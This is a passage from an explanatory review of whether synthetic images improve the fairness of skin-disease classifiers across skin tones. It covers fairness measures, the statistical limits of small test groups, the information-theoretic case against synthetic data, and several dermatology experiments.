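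Zietlow and colleagues also report a small real case that resembles set B. They trained classifiers on 10,000 real faces, then added faces made by a GAN. Averaged over 32 tasks, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.7% to 85.9%. The average gap in true-positive rates between men and women grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so adding the GAN faces would have counted as a failure if only the gap had been reported.

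Levelling down is sometimes defensible. Most colleges could not afford to fund women's sports as generously as men's, so equal funding may require cutting the men's budget. Mittelstadt and colleagues also describe an Oregon county that suspended all marriage licences in support of same-sex couples, and they suggest that a developer could degrade a model to stop a company from deploying it before it works for everyone. Neither argument fits set A, because lowering accuracy on light skin frees nothing that the hospital could use to improve accuracy on dark skin, and a permanent loss of accuracy is a poor form of protest. Levelling down can also insult the people it is supposed to help, as when Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them.

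*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes a system that Meta adopted under a legal settlement. The system made ad delivery more even by the settlement's own measure, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

Equalising something else does not remove the risk. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that equalising the proportion of people above some minimum can lower that proportion in every group. A floor for each group works better. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline below which no group may fall, and *Yielding Fairness* (2026) similarly limits each group's rate of objections to a system's decisions. If the floors are the real data's 90% and 70%, set B passes and set A fails.

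Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a minimum rate that applies to every group. *OxonFair* (2024) demonstrates this on the Fitzpatrick17k photographs by requiring a true-positive rate of at least 70% for each group. This usually lowers overall accuracy more than equalising the rates would. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a classifier by its worst-group accuracy, which also rules out set A. Used alone, that measure would rank a classifier with group accuracies of 75% and 71% above one with 90% and 70%, so a study should also report the accuracy for every group.

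### What changes when synthetic data replaces real data

The measures above describe a classifier, and they do not separate the effect of synthetic data from a gap that real data would have produced anyway. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, propose a definition that does. For each group k, it starts from

change for group k = usefulness of the synthetic data for group k − usefulness of the real data for group k

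In the hospital example, usefulness is the resulting classifier's accuracy on real test images from the group. Synthetic data has no disparate impact if the changes in usefulness for any two groups differ by no more than a tolerance, τ, which depends on the application. With set A, accuracy changes by −5 points on light skin and −2 on dark skin, a difference of 3. With set B, the changes are +2 and +1, a difference of 1. If τ is 2 points, set B passes and set A fails, with set A harming the light-skin group more.

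A synthetic data set can pass this test even if the classifier is less accurate for one group than another, as Andrey and colleagues point out. If switching from real to synthetic data lowered accuracy from 90% to 80% for one group and from 70% to 60% for another, there would be no disparate impact because both groups would lose 10 points, but the 20-point gap would remain.

When there are two groups and the same one stays behind, the difference between their changes equals the change in the accuracy gap, whether the gap grows or shrinks. A synthetic set that raised accuracy on dark skin from 70% to 85% and left light skin at 90% would have a disparate impact of 15 points. This measure makes sense for replacement, where the synthetic data should behave like the real data, but makes little sense for augmentation, which often aims to help one group more than another. For either use, the change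 for each group, with its sign, is more informative than a pass or a fail.

Usefulness can also mean how closely a group's synthetic records resemble its real ones. Carrión and Norouzi compared generated skin images with real ones on three similarity measures, and no skin tone scored best on all three. In experiments on survey records, Andrey and colleagues found that closer resemblance does not always come with higher classifier accuracy.

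An older line of research tries to generate data that is fairer than the real data. Van Breugel and van der Schaar give the example of parole decisions that depend on ethnicity. A debiasing generator removes or weakens that dependence while keeping the rest of the data as realistic as possible. By contrast, adding images of a scarce group changes how many records each group has but does not change the link between group and outcome.

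Andrey and colleagues assume that the real data is sound and treat any departure from it as an error. A generator that reproduced the real data's patterns exactly would be fair by their definition. It would be useless for debiasing, though, because debiasing is meant to remove a pattern that should not be in the real data.

In medicine either assumption can be wrong. If a cancer really is rarer on dark skin, a generator that removes the link between skin tone and cancer trains the classifier on the wrong risk. If the labels are wrong, a faithful generator reproduces the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite a test of one large chest X-ray archive in which the automatic "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 54%. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect.) Testing on real images with the same faulty labels would not reveal the mistakes. In dermatology this is a particular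 worry for dark skin, where diagnoses made from photographs are less reliable.

Debiasing can also make data less useful by removing patterns that help to predict the outcome, so van Breugel and van der Schaar suggest a threshold rather than complete equality. One example is the American 80% rule, under which a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 80% of the other group's. Failing this test is also known as disparate impact, but the test compares outcomes, not changes in usefulness. A dataset that looks fair can still produce an unfair classifier. Preventing this requires knowing where people will use the classifier, which a hospital that publishes data may not know. With images, mistakes in the group labels are a further difficulty.

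### How small groups limit the evidence

Measured accuracy depends on which patients happen to be in the test set. For a true accuracy p and n independent test images, the typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a group with 40 images and 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40), or about 4.7 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, here from roughly 81% to 99%. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 7.2 points. The gap between these two groups has a standard error of 8.7 points, so a measured gap of 20 points is compatible with a true gap from about 3 to 37 points.

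Forty dark-skin test images is a realistic number, since each round of testing in Carrión and Norouzi's study had about 41. Only about 10 of the 40 would show cancers, so a detection rate near 70% would have a standard error of about 14 points. Each image would also count for 2.5 points of accuracy, so the test could not detect a gain as small as set B's one point on dark skin.

Chance also produces gaps in measured accuracy between groups whose true accuracy is the same. If a classifier were truly 90% accurate on all six Fitzpatrick types and were tested on 40 images of each, its best and worst measured accuracies would differ by about 12 points on average, and PQD would be about 0.87.

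Paired comparisons measure the difference between two classifiers more precisely with the same images. The researcher tests both classifiers on identical images and counts those that only one classifies correctly. Suppose that, on 200 images of dark skin, adding synthetic data corrects 14 mistakes and introduces 4 new ones, which raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. If the researcher treats the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of patients, the 5-point gain has a standard error of 4.5 points and could easily be due to chance. The paired calculation gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

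Zhang and colleagues' study is a good example to follow. They held back a sixth of the images for testing and divided the rest into five parts. They then trained five versions of each model, using a different part each time to choose its settings. They calculated 95% ranges by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result many times on random redraws of the test images. They calculated these ranges for each method's score and also for its difference from a common baseline.

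With small datasets, researchers often split the images into folds and test on each fold in turn. On DDI, using five folds means that all 207 dark-skin images are tested, which cuts the standard error at 90% accuracy from 4.7 to 2.1 points. But the five training sets overlap heavily, so the results are not five independent experiments, and repeating the procedure adds no patients. A study of synthetic data also has to retrain the generator for each fold without the test images, or information about them can reach the classifier. Generating several synthetic datasets from the same photographs shows how much a result depends on which synthetic images were used.

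Sample sizes are smallest for intersectional groups, which combine traits, such as older women with dark skin. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate for light-skinned women and dark-skinned men, and 70% accurate for dark-skinned women and light-skinned men. If the four groups are equally large, accuracy is 80% for each skin tone and for each sex, so checking either trait alone would not reveal the 20-point gap. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) cites audits that found gaps of this kind. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis rates on chest X-rays differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each of those groups had more than 25,000 images, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

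Skin datasets are far smaller. Splitting DDI by three skin tones, two sexes and four age bands would give 24 groups with an average of 27 images, about seven of them cancers. With so many groups, the classifier will appear to do badly on a few by chance, which is a reason to name the groups of interest before testing. A perfect score in one group is also weak evidence that the classifier works well there, because a classifier that misses a third of the group's cancers would still catch seven out of seven about 6% of the time.

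## Where a synthetic image of darker skin gets its information

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 photographs of psoriasis, none showing very dark (type VI) skin. It trains a generator on them and uses it to make images of psoriasis on that skin type. The images may look convincing, but no patient with type VI skin contributed to them. Whether they can still help a classifier depends on what other data the generator uses.

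### The sceptical argument

The case against such pictures has four steps:

1. The generator's only contact with patients is through its training photographs. Its other input is random numbers.
2. Random numbers contain no information about patients.
3. Processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source.
4. The photographs and the synthetic images together therefore contain no more information about patients than the photographs alone, so a classifier cannot learn from them how psoriasis looks on skin that the photographs do not show.

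Step 3 is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be the facts about patients, D the photographs, and S the synthetic images made from D. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

I(X; S) ≤ I(X; D) and I(X; D, S) = I(X; D)

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) concludes that synthetic data can help only if something from outside enters the process, such as another dataset or a check against the real world. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar limit for Fisher information, which measures how precisely a sample can determine an unknown quantity. An analyst who generates 900 images from 100 photographs and treats the total as 1,000 patients is double counting, and will calculate a standard error about a third of the correct size.

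*Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* (2024) applies the argument to replacing real data with synthetic data. Apart from chance effects, a classifier trained only on synthetic data should do no better than one trained on the real data used to train the generator. This limit does not apply if the generator was also trained on other data.

The argument is correct about information, but accuracy can rise without new information. A classifier trained on a few dozen photographs often learns accidental features of those photographs, and a generator smooths out some of those features. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes this as trading variance (error from the accidents of a small sample) for bias (error that the generator introduces). More synthetic samples reduce the total error, but not below a minimum that depends on the generator.

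Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, measured how synthetic images affect classifier accuracy when no outside data is used. They trained four kinds of generator and four kinds of classifier on six image datasets, including DermaMNIST, which has 6,306 small training pictures of skin lesions and only 72 in its rarest class. Adding synthetic images raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. The images tended to help most when they were hard to tell from real ones and the classifier had room to improve. Simple transformations of the real photographs, such as flips and crops, also achieved most of the largest gains.

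Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) ran a larger test on skin lesions in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*. They trained a diffusion model on 8,012 dermoscopic photographs, then added the same number of its images, picked at random, to those photographs to train a classifier. The classifier's average F2 score, which gives missed cases more weight than F1 does, rose from 0.515 to 0.556 over seven diagnoses. They trained the real-only classifier just once, but all 30 classifiers trained with randomly picked synthetic images scored higher.

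So a generator trained only on the hospital's own photographs might improve the classifier overall, which could help patients with type VI skin. In terms of Rolf and colleagues' law, it could reduce the part of their error that images from any group reduce, but not the part that only images of type VI skin can reduce.

Even flipping an image adds the developer's knowledge that a mirror-image melanoma is still a melanoma, which the dataset lacks. Defenders of synthetic data mostly rely on similar outside knowledge, which can come from public images or from an assumption about how disease and skin colour combine. A third defence, rebalancing the dataset, does not depend on new knowledge.

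### Knowledge from public images

Many dermatology generators start from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on billions of captioned pictures from the web. Step 1 of the sceptical argument is false for these generators, because their training data includes pictures of people outside the hospital's archive. The sceptic can answer that the developer should train the classifier on those web pictures directly.

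Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, made this comparison on everyday image categories. They further trained CLIP, a general image model, either on pictures that Stable Diffusion generated for the task or on real pictures of the same subjects, retrieved from Stable Diffusion's own training data. On recognising aircraft models, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took about 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones, and adding generated aircraft images to the retrieved set lowered accuracy.

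Part of the problem was errors in small details. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong number of engines or wheels. Dermatology is vulnerable to the same kind of error because small details often distinguish one disease from another.

Geng and colleagues say their result does not apply if the generator's training images are private, and so cannot be retrieved, or if a generator can combine familiar elements into images that its training collection lacks. They mention an earlier medical study in which generated images beat retrieved ones, but its researchers had first adapted Stable Diffusion with real medical images, so the generator had information that the web collection did not. Geng and colleagues left fairness between groups to later work.

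Generators that make better-looking images have not solved the problem. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They trained classifiers only on each model's images of 200 everyday categories and tested them on real photographs. When the prompts were just category names, accuracy fell as the models got newer. The newer models' images were more attractive but captured less of the variety in real photographs. Prompting with detailed captions improved accuracy, but the captions came from real photographs, which a developer who needs synthetic data may not have.

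Public image generators appear to contain little information about skin disease. *From Majority to Minority* (Wang, Chung and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion, without adapting it, to generate images of seven skin conditions from their names, then trained a classifier on those images. The classifier was right on 18.8% of real photographs of light skin and 21.2% of those of dark skin, while guessing would be right on 14.3%. With 56 test images for each skin tone, these results are hardly distinguishable from guessing. When the generator instead altered real photographs of the conditions, accuracy was 48.2% on light skin and 69.6% on dark skin. The photographs must therefore have supplied most of the information about disease.

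Kumarasinghe and colleagues cite a separate 2025 study, also led by a researcher named Wang, which found that diffusion images of skin disease were often medically inaccurate. The images initially lowered diagnostic accuracy. The researchers then corrected the generator with outside information, in the form of expert feedback, and the new images raised accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points.

*FairSkin* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that widely used image generators produce images of white people more readily than images of Black people. That evidence comes from general images, not medical ones, but it suggests that developers should specify skin tone in the prompt and check the result.

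### Moving lesions from light skin to dark

Recombination is the reply that best fits the hospital's problem. The archive shows the disease on light skin, and healthy dark skin is easy to photograph, so a program might combine the two. For a classifier to learn correctly from the resulting images, changing the skin colour must preserve the diagnosis and alter the visible signs of disease as real dark skin would.

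Rezk, Eltorki and El-Dakhakhni (2022), in *Improving Skin Color Diversity in Cancer Detection*, tried two methods, style transfer and deep blending. Style transfer uses a network trained on everyday photographs to extract features from a lesion picture and from a picture of healthy dark skin. Starting from random noise, it repeatedly adjusts a new image to reduce two penalties, one for departing from the lesion picture's content and one for departing from the dark skin's colour and texture. Deep blending cuts out the lesion, places it on the dark skin and adjusts the border until it fits.

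They applied each method to 920 photographs of light and intermediate skin, using one picture each of tan, brown and black skin, which gave 2,760 images per method. Almost all the information about darker skin in these images therefore came from three photographs. Style transfer preserved the structure of the lesions better, and viewers called its images real 62% of the time, about as often as real photographs (60%).

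Eight dermatologists then diagnosed 20 real photographs and 60 style-transfer images without knowing which were which. They were right on 76% of the real ones and 75% of the generated ones, which seems to support the assumption. But the average hides a large change for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer:

| Images of basal cell carcinoma | Correctly diagnosed |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69% |
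| Generated, tan skin | 81% |
| Generated, brown skin | 44% |
| Generated, dark skin | 38% |

On the dark version, 62% of the answers were melanoma. The dermatologists recognised generated melanomas on dark skin 94% of the time, but probably because they called most dark spots there melanoma. The survey covered ten conditions with 20 images per skin colour, so each of these percentages is based on about two images. Dermatologists also mistake real carcinomas on dark skin for melanoma, and the survey has no separate figure for those, so the drop might reflect a real difficulty instead of a fault in the images, though an image can still keep its label after losing the signs that justified it.

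Adding the style-transfer images raised a cancer classifier's AUROC on real photographs from 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.66 for flips, rotations and added noise. Accuracy rose from 56% to 76%, but 84% of the test images were malignant, so labelling every image malignant would have scored 84%. Rezk and colleagues did not report accuracy by skin tone, and only 11 of the 607 test images showed black skin.

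Redness is harder to recolour correctly than a pigmented spot. Inflamed skin looks red because of extra blood near the surface. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, lies above most of this blood and absorbs much of the light that would make it visible. On dark skin, the same inflammation may look purple, brown or grey, or show mainly as a change in texture. Correct recolouring would therefore have to change the inflamed area differently from the skin around it, and photographs of light skin do not show how.

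Deep blending mostly leaves the inside of the lesion alone, so a red rash would stay red. A uniform tint makes a different mistake. Kabir (2026), in *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, used a GAN to make 5,000 medium-toned and 5,000 dark-toned images. The generator received random noise and a code for skin tone, and the program then blended a fixed brown into every pixel. For dark skin the formula was

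new colour = 0.2 × generated colour + 0.8 × brown

Blending adds the same brown to every pixel, so each colour difference shrinks to a fifth of its original size. If healthy skin has a green value of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a red patch has 0.40, blending changes these values to 0.31 and 0.26, and the difference falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The tint fades the visible signs of blood, pigment and texture equally, whereas real dark skin hides some signs more than others.

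The tone code could not correct this, because Kabir assigned tones to the training images at random. Kabir also assigned diagnoses to the finished images, in the same proportions as in HAM10000, so an image labelled melanoma may not look like one. Adding the images to HAM10000 raised a classifier's accuracy from 17.7% to 24.9%. However, about 67% of HAM10000 consists of ordinary moles, so a classifier that labelled every image a mole would score about 67% on a test set with the same mix. Kabir does not report the classifier's accuracy by skin tone. Kabir presents the dataset as material for experiments, not as clinically realistic, and acknowledges that its light-skin source limits it.

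An image that shows a disease incorrectly may be worse than no image. A classifier trained on bright red eczema on dark skin may learn to rely on redness and miss eczema that looks purple. These experiments do not test that risk, because Rezk and colleagues' survey included no eczema or psoriasis, and HAM10000 contains no inflammatory rashes.

### When the generator alters real photographs

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence for recombination, because they measured accuracy on real dark-skin photographs of seven conditions, including psoriasis. Their method combines several of the techniques described earlier:

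1. Textual inversion finds a new prompt entry for each disease.
2. LoRA adapts Stable Diffusion to the training photographs.
3. The program adds noise to a real photograph, usually of light skin, and removes it again under a prompt that names the disease and a dark skin type. The remaining traces of the photograph guide the shape of the lesion.
4. The program makes five such images for every real one, and a classifier trains on all of them.

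The real training set always included 1,228 light-skin photographs. Wang and colleagues ran the experiment with no dark-skin photographs and again with 56, and tested both versions on 291 others. The accuracies for three standard types of classifier were:

| Classifier | No dark-skin photos, real only | No dark-skin photos, with synthetic | 56 dark-skin photos, real only | 56 dark-skin photos, with synthetic |
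|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.6% | 58.1% | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4% | 56.5% | 50.3% | 61.3% |
| ViT-B-16 | 57.7% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

Without any dark-skin photographs of disease, synthetic images added 2.5 to 7.1 points. This contradicts the sceptic's conclusion but not the theorem, because Stable Diffusion added outside information about skin colour. The 56 real photographs alone added 0.9 to 4.4 points. Using both added 8.1 to 13.5 points, more than the sum of the separate gains for every classifier, probably because the generator also learned from the 56 photographs, which improved all the synthetic images.

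It is uncertain how much of the gain came from darker skin. Wang and colleagues did not report a comparison in which the synthetic images kept their original light skin. Such images might also have helped, by adding variety or giving the classifier more training steps. The results also combine all seven conditions, so a gain on skin cancer could hide a loss on psoriasis.

### Rebalancing

The rebalancing argument is that synthetic images can help even if they contain nothing new. Training minimises the average error, so a classifier trained on 1,000 light-skin images and 50 dark-skin ones can do poorly on dark skin and still have a low average error. Adding 950 synthetic dark-skin images gives the two groups equal weight in that average.

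But a developer can get the same influence by counting each real dark-skin image 20 times. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, prove a version of this for rare categories. If the synthetic examples follow the true distribution of the rare category, adding them has the same effect on an ideal classifier as giving that category more weight. Otherwise, they add a distortion that no simple adjustment of the classifier's scores can remove.

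Experiments tested 91 ways of making synthetic examples, mostly on tables of medical and financial records. The median gain in F1 was below 0.01 compared with the best of three simple alternatives (doing nothing, giving the rare category more weight, or moving the cut-off score). In 77–93% of cases, the synthetic examples made the predicted probabilities less reliable. These experiments concerned rare outcomes, not demographic groups. Image classifiers can also memorise 50 photographs if trained on them repeatedly, so varied synthetic copies may help in a way that extra weight does not. Still, a study that claims synthetic images improve balance should compare them with reweighted real images.

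FairSkin, the system that Zhang, Yao and colleagues built, rebalances the generator as well as the classifier. They used five diseases from Fitzpatrick17k and three groups that they call Caucasian, Asian and African, although the dataset records skin type and not race. The 15 combinations of disease and group had between 12 and 412 images. FairSkin works at three levels:

1. While training the generator, it gives each image a weight of 1/N or 1/√N, where N is the number of images in its combination. An image from the smallest combination counts 34 times as much as one from the largest under 1/N, and about 6 times as much under 1/√N.
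2. It penalises the generator for predicting very different noise when the label changes. Small combinations can then borrow from large ones, though the penalty could also blur real differences between them.
3. While training the classifier, it adds more synthetic images for small combinations or gives more weight to groups with low accuracy.

The fairness measure was a parity gap, which resembles DPM except that a lower value is fairer. The gap was 18.2 without synthetic images. Adding ordinary synthetic images from an unbalanced generator widened it to 25.0. Weighting the generator's training images by 1/N reduced it to 15.3, and the full system reduced it to 10.0. Synthetic images can therefore make unequal treatment worse if the generator inherits the imbalance in its training images.

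Overall accuracy improved only slightly. It rose for the groups that had done worst and fell a little for those that had done best. The team tested on a tenth of the images, which left about one test image in the smallest combination, so results for small groups are very uncertain.

### Whether generators reproduce dark skin less well

Even a balanced training set may not make a generator equally good at every skin tone. *Are generative models fair?* (2025) tested this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The researchers trained the VAE on 1,668 Fitzpatrick17k images, with either all light skin, an equal mix of light and dark, or all dark skin. They repeated this ten times and measured the reconstruction error on 500 light-skin and 500 dark-skin images.

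Each group's error fell as its share of the training data rose, but with an equal mix the error was still clearly higher on dark skin. Even a VAE trained only on dark skin reconstructed dark skin slightly less well than one trained only on light skin reconstructed light skin. The VAE's own measure of uncertainty was about the same for both groups, so it didn't reflect the higher error on dark skin.

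The difference in reconstruction error may come from the specific diseases shown, which differed between the groups, rather than from skin tone. The example images of light skin showed sharply outlined lesions, while those of dark skin showed diffuse rashes, which may be harder to reconstruct. A lower reconstruction error also does not guarantee more useful training images.

For images made from scratch, researchers usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network trained on everyday photographs turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The score compares the averages (μ) and the spreads and correlations (Σ) of these numbers in the real set (r) and the synthetic set (s):

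FID = |μ_r − μ_s|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score means the sets are more alike. In Zhang, Yao and colleagues' study, an ordinary diffusion model scored 81 for the Caucasian group and 126 for the African group. FairSkin reduced the African group's score to 114.5 and barely changed the Caucasian group's.

The difference between groups is hard to interpret because FID tends to be higher when there are few real images. Kumarasinghe and colleagues note that a full estimate of the covariance matrix Σ needs roughly 2,048 real and 2,048 synthetic images. Fitzpatrick17k has 2,168 images of types V–VI, but they are spread over more than 100 diseases, so FID can't be calculated reliably for a single disease on dark skin. Comparing two generators on the same group is safer. In Carrión and Norouzi's tests on DDI, where the three skin-tone groups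 are about the same size, the highest FID was only 1.22 times the lowest, which was for medium skin.

### Whether image-quality scores predict usefulness

Kumarasinghe and colleagues tested 16 quality scores for choosing which synthetic images to keep. They generated 275,472 skin-lesion images at various settings, used each score to select 8,012 of them, and trained a classifier on each selection. They then measured each classifier's F2 on real photographs.

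Selecting images by FID gave an average F2 of 0.511, compared with 0.475 for random selection and 0.542 for training on the real photographs. FID selection raised F2 from 0.548 to 0.680 for vascular lesions, but not for dermatofibroma, a rare benign growth, where F2 was 0.137 compared with 0.156 for random selection, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 12 scores that rate images one at a time, 11 did worse than random selection, although each of those results came from a single training run.

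Combining the scores, with different weights for each disease, worked somewhat better. When the team added images selected this way to the real photographs, F2 on a separate test set was about 0.585, compared with 0.570 for selection by FID and 0.556 for random selection. The advantage over FID did not appear with a second type of classifier. The setting with the best FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs, so choosing by FID may increase the risk of revealing a patient's picture.

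In Adamkiewicz and colleagues' experiments with category names as prompts, the models that scored highest for following the prompt tended to produce the least useful training images. An image can match the prompt "cat" and still add nothing to a training set if the other cat images look the same.

Expert review can assess what automatic scores miss. Kumarasinghe and colleagues review a study by Luschi and others in which a standard similarity score for 25 synthetic melanomas had no significant relationship with how accurately 17 dermatologists diagnosed them. The review also describes a 2026 study by Nagi and others in which paediatric dermatologists approved or rejected synthetic images one by one. Training with only the approved images worked better than training on real images alone or adding the whole unfiltered set. The gain was largest for patients with dark skin, but there were only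 seven of them.

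## Adding synthetic images to real ones in dermatology

When a classifier improves after a developer adds synthetic images, the cause may be something else. The developer may have added new real photographs at the same time, because the generator needed them as a starting point. A larger training set also usually gives the classifier more training steps. Dermatology experiments differ in how well they separate these effects, and they measured accuracy on dark skin using about 30 to 200 images.

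### Eight photographs and 32 synthetic variations

In *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models*, Sagers, Groh and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on seven conditions from Fitzpatrick17k, using either skin types I–II alone or types V–VI alone. For three of the conditions, they then used OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 to add images of skin types from the other end of the scale.

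The team started from eight real photographs per condition, called seeds. They cropped each seed to the diseased area and gave it to DALL·E 2 with a prompt naming the disease, body part and skin colour. DALL·E 2 made about eight versions of each seed, and the team kept the four that looked most realistic and medically plausible, which gave 32 synthetic images per condition for each end of the scale. One condition, neutrophilic dermatoses, is a group of inflammatory diseases in which white blood cells collect in the skin.

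| Condition | Skin types tested (images) | Without these skin types | With 8 seeds | With 8 seeds and 32 synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophilic dermatoses | V–VI (37) | 24.3% | 59.4% | 67.5% |
| Psoriasis | V–VI (77) | 75.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | V–VI (55) | 54.5% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Neutrophilic dermatoses | I–II (177) | 17.5% | 31.0% | 61.0% |
| Psoriasis | I–II (337) | 24.9% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
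| Squamous cell carcinoma | I–II (272) | 27.2% | 34.9% | 57.7% |

On dark skin, most of the improvement came from the eight real seed photographs. Adding the synthetic images produced three more correct answers for neutrophilic dermatoses, four more for squamous cell carcinoma and none for psoriasis. On light skin, the synthetic images added 14 to 30 points, more than the seed photographs had added. This is probably because the classifiers tested on light skin were trained on dark skin, for which there were far fewer images. Fitzpatrick17k has about 350 images of the seven conditions on types V–VI and almost 1,300 on types I–II, so 32 extra images made more difference to the smaller set.

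Some of the gain on light skin probably came with more errors on other conditions. Accuracy for a single condition is its true-positive rate, which rises if the classifier gives that diagnosis more often. On light skin, when the team added synthetic squamous cell carcinomas, accuracy on real basal cell carcinomas fell from 66.4% to 30.7%.

The team also varied the number of synthetic images. Accuracy for neutrophilic dermatoses on dark skin was 29% with two or eight synthetic images, 58% with 16 and 68% with 32. But the seed images alone had given 59%, so either the smaller sets lacked the seed images or accuracy varies by tens of percentage points between training runs. Sagers and colleagues also could not rule out that OpenAI had trained DALL·E 2 on some of the test photographs.

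### How much a synthetic image is worth

A larger experiment by some of the same researchers measured how the benefit depends on the number of real photographs. Sagers, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Medical Image Classifiers with Synthetic Data from Latent Diffusion Models*, made 458,920 synthetic images with Stable Diffusion. They made some by replacing only the centre of a photograph, some by replacing the centre and then the border, and some from a text prompt alone. They then trained classifiers to tell apart the nine most common conditions in Fitzpatrick17k, using between one and 228 photographs of each condition, with or without ten synthetic images per photograph.

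With 32 photographs per condition, adding synthetic images raised accuracy by up to 13.2 percentage points. With 228, the change ranged from a gain of 2.0 points to a loss of 2.2, depending on the method, and could all be due to chance. In one comparison, adding ten synthetic images for each photograph helped about as much as doubling the number of photographs. Accuracy was 29.4% with 32 photographs plus 320 synthetic images and 26.3% with 64 photographs alone, a difference that could also be due to chance. Guessing would give 11%.

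When the team added 25, 50 or 75 synthetic images per photograph instead of ten, accuracy sometimes rose further and sometimes fell, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

The same study used DDI to test accuracy across skin tones. The team held back 32 images from each of the three skin-tone groups and trained both the generator and the classifier on the other 560, so the generator learned from no dermatology photographs that the classifier didn't also have. The table shows the largest gains the team highlighted, next to the accuracy from calling every lesion in DDI benign.

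| Skin types | Every lesion called benign | Real images only | Real and synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 76% | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| III–IV | 69% | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| V–VI | 77% | 76.9% | 84.4% |

The classifiers trained only on real images were about as accurate as a rule that always predicts no cancer. With synthetic images, accuracy exceeded that rule by 4, 13 and 7 points. This is more encouraging than a small rise from an already useful level, but the evidence is limited. The 7.5-point gain on dark skin is equivalent to two or three of the 32 test images. The team averaged five training runs, but that does not increase the number of patients. The best method also varied by group, so the table overstates the accuracy a developer could expect from choosing one method in advance. None of the three gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

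### Learning from photographs without a diagnosis

Hospitals often have many photographs that no expert has labelled. An ordinary classifier cannot learn a diagnosis from them, but a generator can use them to learn what skin, lesions and local cameras look like. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, which a team at Google published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, tested this with three collections:

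- 16,530 labelled cases from an American teledermatology service, covering 27 conditions
- 6,639 photographs from Australia, mostly of high-risk conditions
- 3,900 photographs from a Colombian teledermatology service

The classifier received diagnoses only for the American cases. The generator also learned from unlabelled photographs from all three places.

A diffusion model generated small images, and a second model enlarged them to 256 by 256 pixels. One version of the diffusion model took a diagnosis as input, and another took a diagnosis and a group, such as "melanoma" and "male". For the unlabelled photographs, the team filled these inputs with zeros. They then generated images with the same mixture of diseases as the real data but an equal share of each group. An earlier version of *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* adds that the team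 left out synthetic images of the four most common conditions, because the benefit came mainly from the rarer ones. The classifier performed best when 75% of its training examples were synthetic.

To test the method with scarce data, the team removed images of an underrepresented group until at most 1,000 or 100 remained, separately for sex, age and skin tone. The best-known results are for sex, with 8,972 training images of women and 115 of men. Adding images conditioned on diagnosis and sex made the classifier 27.3% better at detecting high-risk conditions in the American test set. In the Australian set, the improvement was 63.5%, and the gap between men and women shrank by a factor of 7.5. The high-risk conditions are three skin cancers in the journal article and those three plus hives in the earlier version, but the percentages are the same in both.

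The generator was trained on unlabelled Australian photographs, although the classifier was not trained on any photographs from Australia. The study gives 6,639 as the size of both the Australian collection and the Australian test set, so the generator may have trained on the test photographs, without their diagnoses. A hospital could legitimately train a generator on its own archive in this way before adopting a classifier. The result is weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform at a hospital whose photographs were not used to train either model.

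The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. The less skewed training set had 107 images labelled "dark brown" or "black", the more skewed one had 12, and the American test set had 72. None of the Australian photographs had either label. The team reported skin-tone fairness only for the American test set, where synthetic images either narrowed the differences in top-three accuracy between skin tones or left them unchanged. The 7.5-fold reduction therefore does not show how the method affects patients with dark skin.

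Three dermatologists also examined 488 of the synthetic images. On average, they judged half of the images good enough to diagnose, and their first diagnosis was right 56% of the time, compared with 54% for a larger panel looking at real photographs. In the study's other two experiments, synthetic images raised the average AUROC on chest X-rays from an outside source by 5.2% and accuracy on tissue slides from an unseen hospital by 7.7 percentage points.

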